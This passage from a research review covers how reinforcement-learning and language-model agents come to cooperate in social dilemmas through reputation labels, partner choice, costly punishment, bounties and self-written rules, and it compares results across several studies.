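Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, found the opposite. Their Q-learners defected in a two-player public goods game without reputations, but cooperated stably once they had labels and a version of stern judging. They needed no fixed agents and no altered reward. The experiments differed in several ways:

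| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Orzan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to partner, as a multiple of the cost | 5 | 3 |
| Partner | New each round | Same for 200 rounds |
| Random exploration | 10% of rounds | 1% of rounds |
| Games in training | Prisoner's dilemma | Four games, including one where cooperating always pays |

Orzan and colleagues attribute their result to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This explanation is hard to accept because cooperation is usually harder to sustain when the gain from it is smaller. By the formula above, the required γ rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

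Playing 200 rounds with one partner seems a more likely cause. The partner's label then mostly reflects how the partner has just treated this agent, so the label works as a memory and makes direct reciprocity possible. Less exploration would also help. Since the researchers did not vary these features one at a time, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Their result also weakened when the agents received a noisy reading of which game they were in. Among neural-network learners without reputations, the cooperation rate in the same dilemma fell from 78 to 16 per cent. Adding reputations raised it to 33 per cent.

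The simulations by Geng and colleagues are a stronger challenge to the 2021 finding because their agents were strangers. A hundred Q-learners started out as defectors, with the benefit again five times the cost, and learned to cooperate with good partners under image scoring. The researchers made this easier by fixing in advance that agents would defect against bad partners. But in further simulations, defectors learned complete strategies under stern judging and seven related norms. These learners could see their own labels, and in the image-scoring run their exploration fell from 100 to 1 per cent. So Q-learners can learn to use reputations among strangers, though whether they do evidently depends on the details of training.

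A designer can also avoid the problem by building reputation into the learning rule. In *Emergence of cooperation*, the rule makes agents with good reputations give more weight to information from their neighbours, so they don't have to learn to use reputation this way.

### A delayed reward that passes through other agents

Reputation also makes credit assignment harder. An agent that helps a stranger gets its reward only after the stranger has rated it, a later partner has seen the rating, and that partner has decided to help.

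Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tested whether a single learner could cope with this when nobody else was learning. The learner joined a community whose members followed fixed rules, so its partners never changed their strategies and there was no disagreement over what ratings meant. It chose how much to give to others and how to rate those who gave to it. In the main test, one of the learner's two partners gave more when both that partner and the learner had high reputations, and the other never gave anything.

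Agents trained with the standard methods shown for this test gave almost nothing, whatever their partner's reputation. This included a method that scaled the agent's rewards by its own reputation. Agents trained with the same kinds of method did fine in communities where a single response was always best, so what they specifically failed to learn was when to give.

Lin and colleagues' own method fits a model of each partner from public behaviour, then calculates how a change in the agent's policy would affect everyone's ratings and, through them, the agent's own reward. It earned 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark. When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between them, its score fell to 79 per cent. The agent still varied its giving but rated everyone the same.

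### Choosing a partner

Partner selection uses the same kind of public record and is much easier to learn. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let each Q-learner see what every other agent had done in its last game and choose whom to play. The chosen agent could not refuse. With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. With a choice of partner, they went through four phases:

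1. Everyone learned to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, agents picked partners that had just cooperated and exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents retaliated against defectors, and exploitation fell.
4. By about episode 15,000, most agents played tit-for-tat and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

Reputation labels alone lack the second phase. In this game, a defector scores 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so choosing a cooperative partner immediately raises an agent's score, even if the agent has no intention of cooperating. Once agents choose this way, those with a record of cooperation play more games. Extra games never lower an agent's total here, because even an exploited cooperator scores 0 rather than losing points. If being exploited lowered the total, being chosen often would be less attractive.

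The system still penalises agents for enforcing it, because retaliating puts a defection on an agent's record and makes others less likely to choose it next time. During the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited from other agents' retaliation without damaging their own records. The result also depended on how much the agents explored. With too little exploration, they never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes, and with too much they cooperated less.

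### Who pays for punishment

In costly punishment, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. If defectors can expect to lose more from being punished than they gain from defecting, cooperation becomes the better choice. But the punisher bears this loss, while everyone shares the benefit of deterrence. An agent that benefits but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free-rider. Agents could punish the non-punishers too, but that also lowers the punisher's payoff, so the same problem recurs.

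Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, show how much depends on who pays. Groups of five Q-learning agents with neural networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents could punish their own partners, agents in other games, or both, and each version ran with and without partner selection. Punishing cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got some of its cost back:

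| Refund for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | All six combinations failed |
| 12 | +2 | All six combinations led to cooperation |

With the smaller refund, the agents never learned to punish, even though punishing a defector also improved an agent's reputation by twice as much as cooperating did. In theory, the better reputation should have attracted enough good partners to make up for what the agent lost by punishing, but it didn't.

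This also means partner selection failed here, although it had worked in 2019. These agents had only 2,000 episodes, and after about that many the 2019 agents were still mostly defecting. These agents also judged partners by a running score and kept them for ten rounds, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

The larger refund amounts to a bounty, and somebody outside the group has to provide it and decide which punishments qualify. Even then, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators for more than a hundred episodes before they learned whom to target. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer chances to earn the bounty, and cooperation levelled off. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but had the lowest total reward, because they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, and each mistaken punishment reduced the two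 agents' combined reward by 13.

Agents will punish at a loss if a designer gives them a reason to, as the envious agents in Harvest did.

### Groups that write their own rules

Language models start with knowledge of what punishment is for, but they may still use punishment badly. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment, agents learned to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But when the experimenters prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheats were themselves punished.

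*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted on with rules that an automated search had found in advance. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, each receiving 10 tokens per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, so an agent that kept all its tokens ended up with 7.5 more than if it had contributed them. Another agent could then spend 1 token to take 3 from it. Three tokens spent this way would take 9 and make free-riding a loss, but each agent was better off if the others spent them.

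The search found a blunt solution in which agents contribute all 10 tokens and spend 1 punishing anyone who doesn't. The agents' own rules set minimum contributions and sometimes a percentage penalty, but never required any member to spend tokens on punishment. The table gives a combined score for productivity, survival and lack of harm, with a maximum of about 0.6.

| Contributions multiplied by | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
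|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the last row, contributing destroys value, but the imposed rules still made agents contribute. The agents' own rules adapted because the agents could see the multiplier.

Niranjani and colleagues found no costly punishment in any of 30 sets of self-made rules, and conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. That may be true, but only about a third of the runs used the game with punishment tokens. The program also eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, which made it dangerous to spend tokens on punishment.

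If the environment enforces the rules, no agent has to give up reward to punish others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five language-model agents in a version of the GovSim lake write laws as short computer programs. A law that won a majority vote then ran automatically every round. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

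In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. Groups without savings then had to remove a member or let someone starve, and only 2.5 per cent of these groups avoided starvation. Agents did propose expulsions, but across all versions of the lake, only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed when a test run had shown voters who would be expelled, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. In a controlled vote on one such law, approval was 8 per cent when the test run showed who would be removed and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the test run showed no effect. These expulsions were meant to reduce demand, not to punish overfishing, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would vote on penalties for cheats. But they do show that a group with automatic enforcement must still agree on what to enforce.

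### What agents still have to learn

These supports differ in whether an agent gains by using them before the others have learned to respond:

| Support | Does it pay an agent from the start? |
|---|---|
| Contract or law that runs automatically | Yes, once a well-designed one is in force |
| Punishment with a sufficient bounty | Yes, while there are defectors to punish |
| Choice of partner | Yes for choosing cooperators, but only later for being one |
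| Reputation labels | No, until enough partners act on them |
| Punishment at the punisher's own expense | No, unless something else repays the cost |

Only automatic enforcement makes cooperation rewarding without agents having to learn how others will respond. Bounties and partner choice still require learning, but the first useful step brings a quick reward, so agents can find it by trial and error. Reputation labels and unfunded punishment offer a selfish learner no such early reward. Language models can skip some of this search, but in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, they did not use a reputation system well despite knowing how it worked, and reputation helped much less than contracts did.
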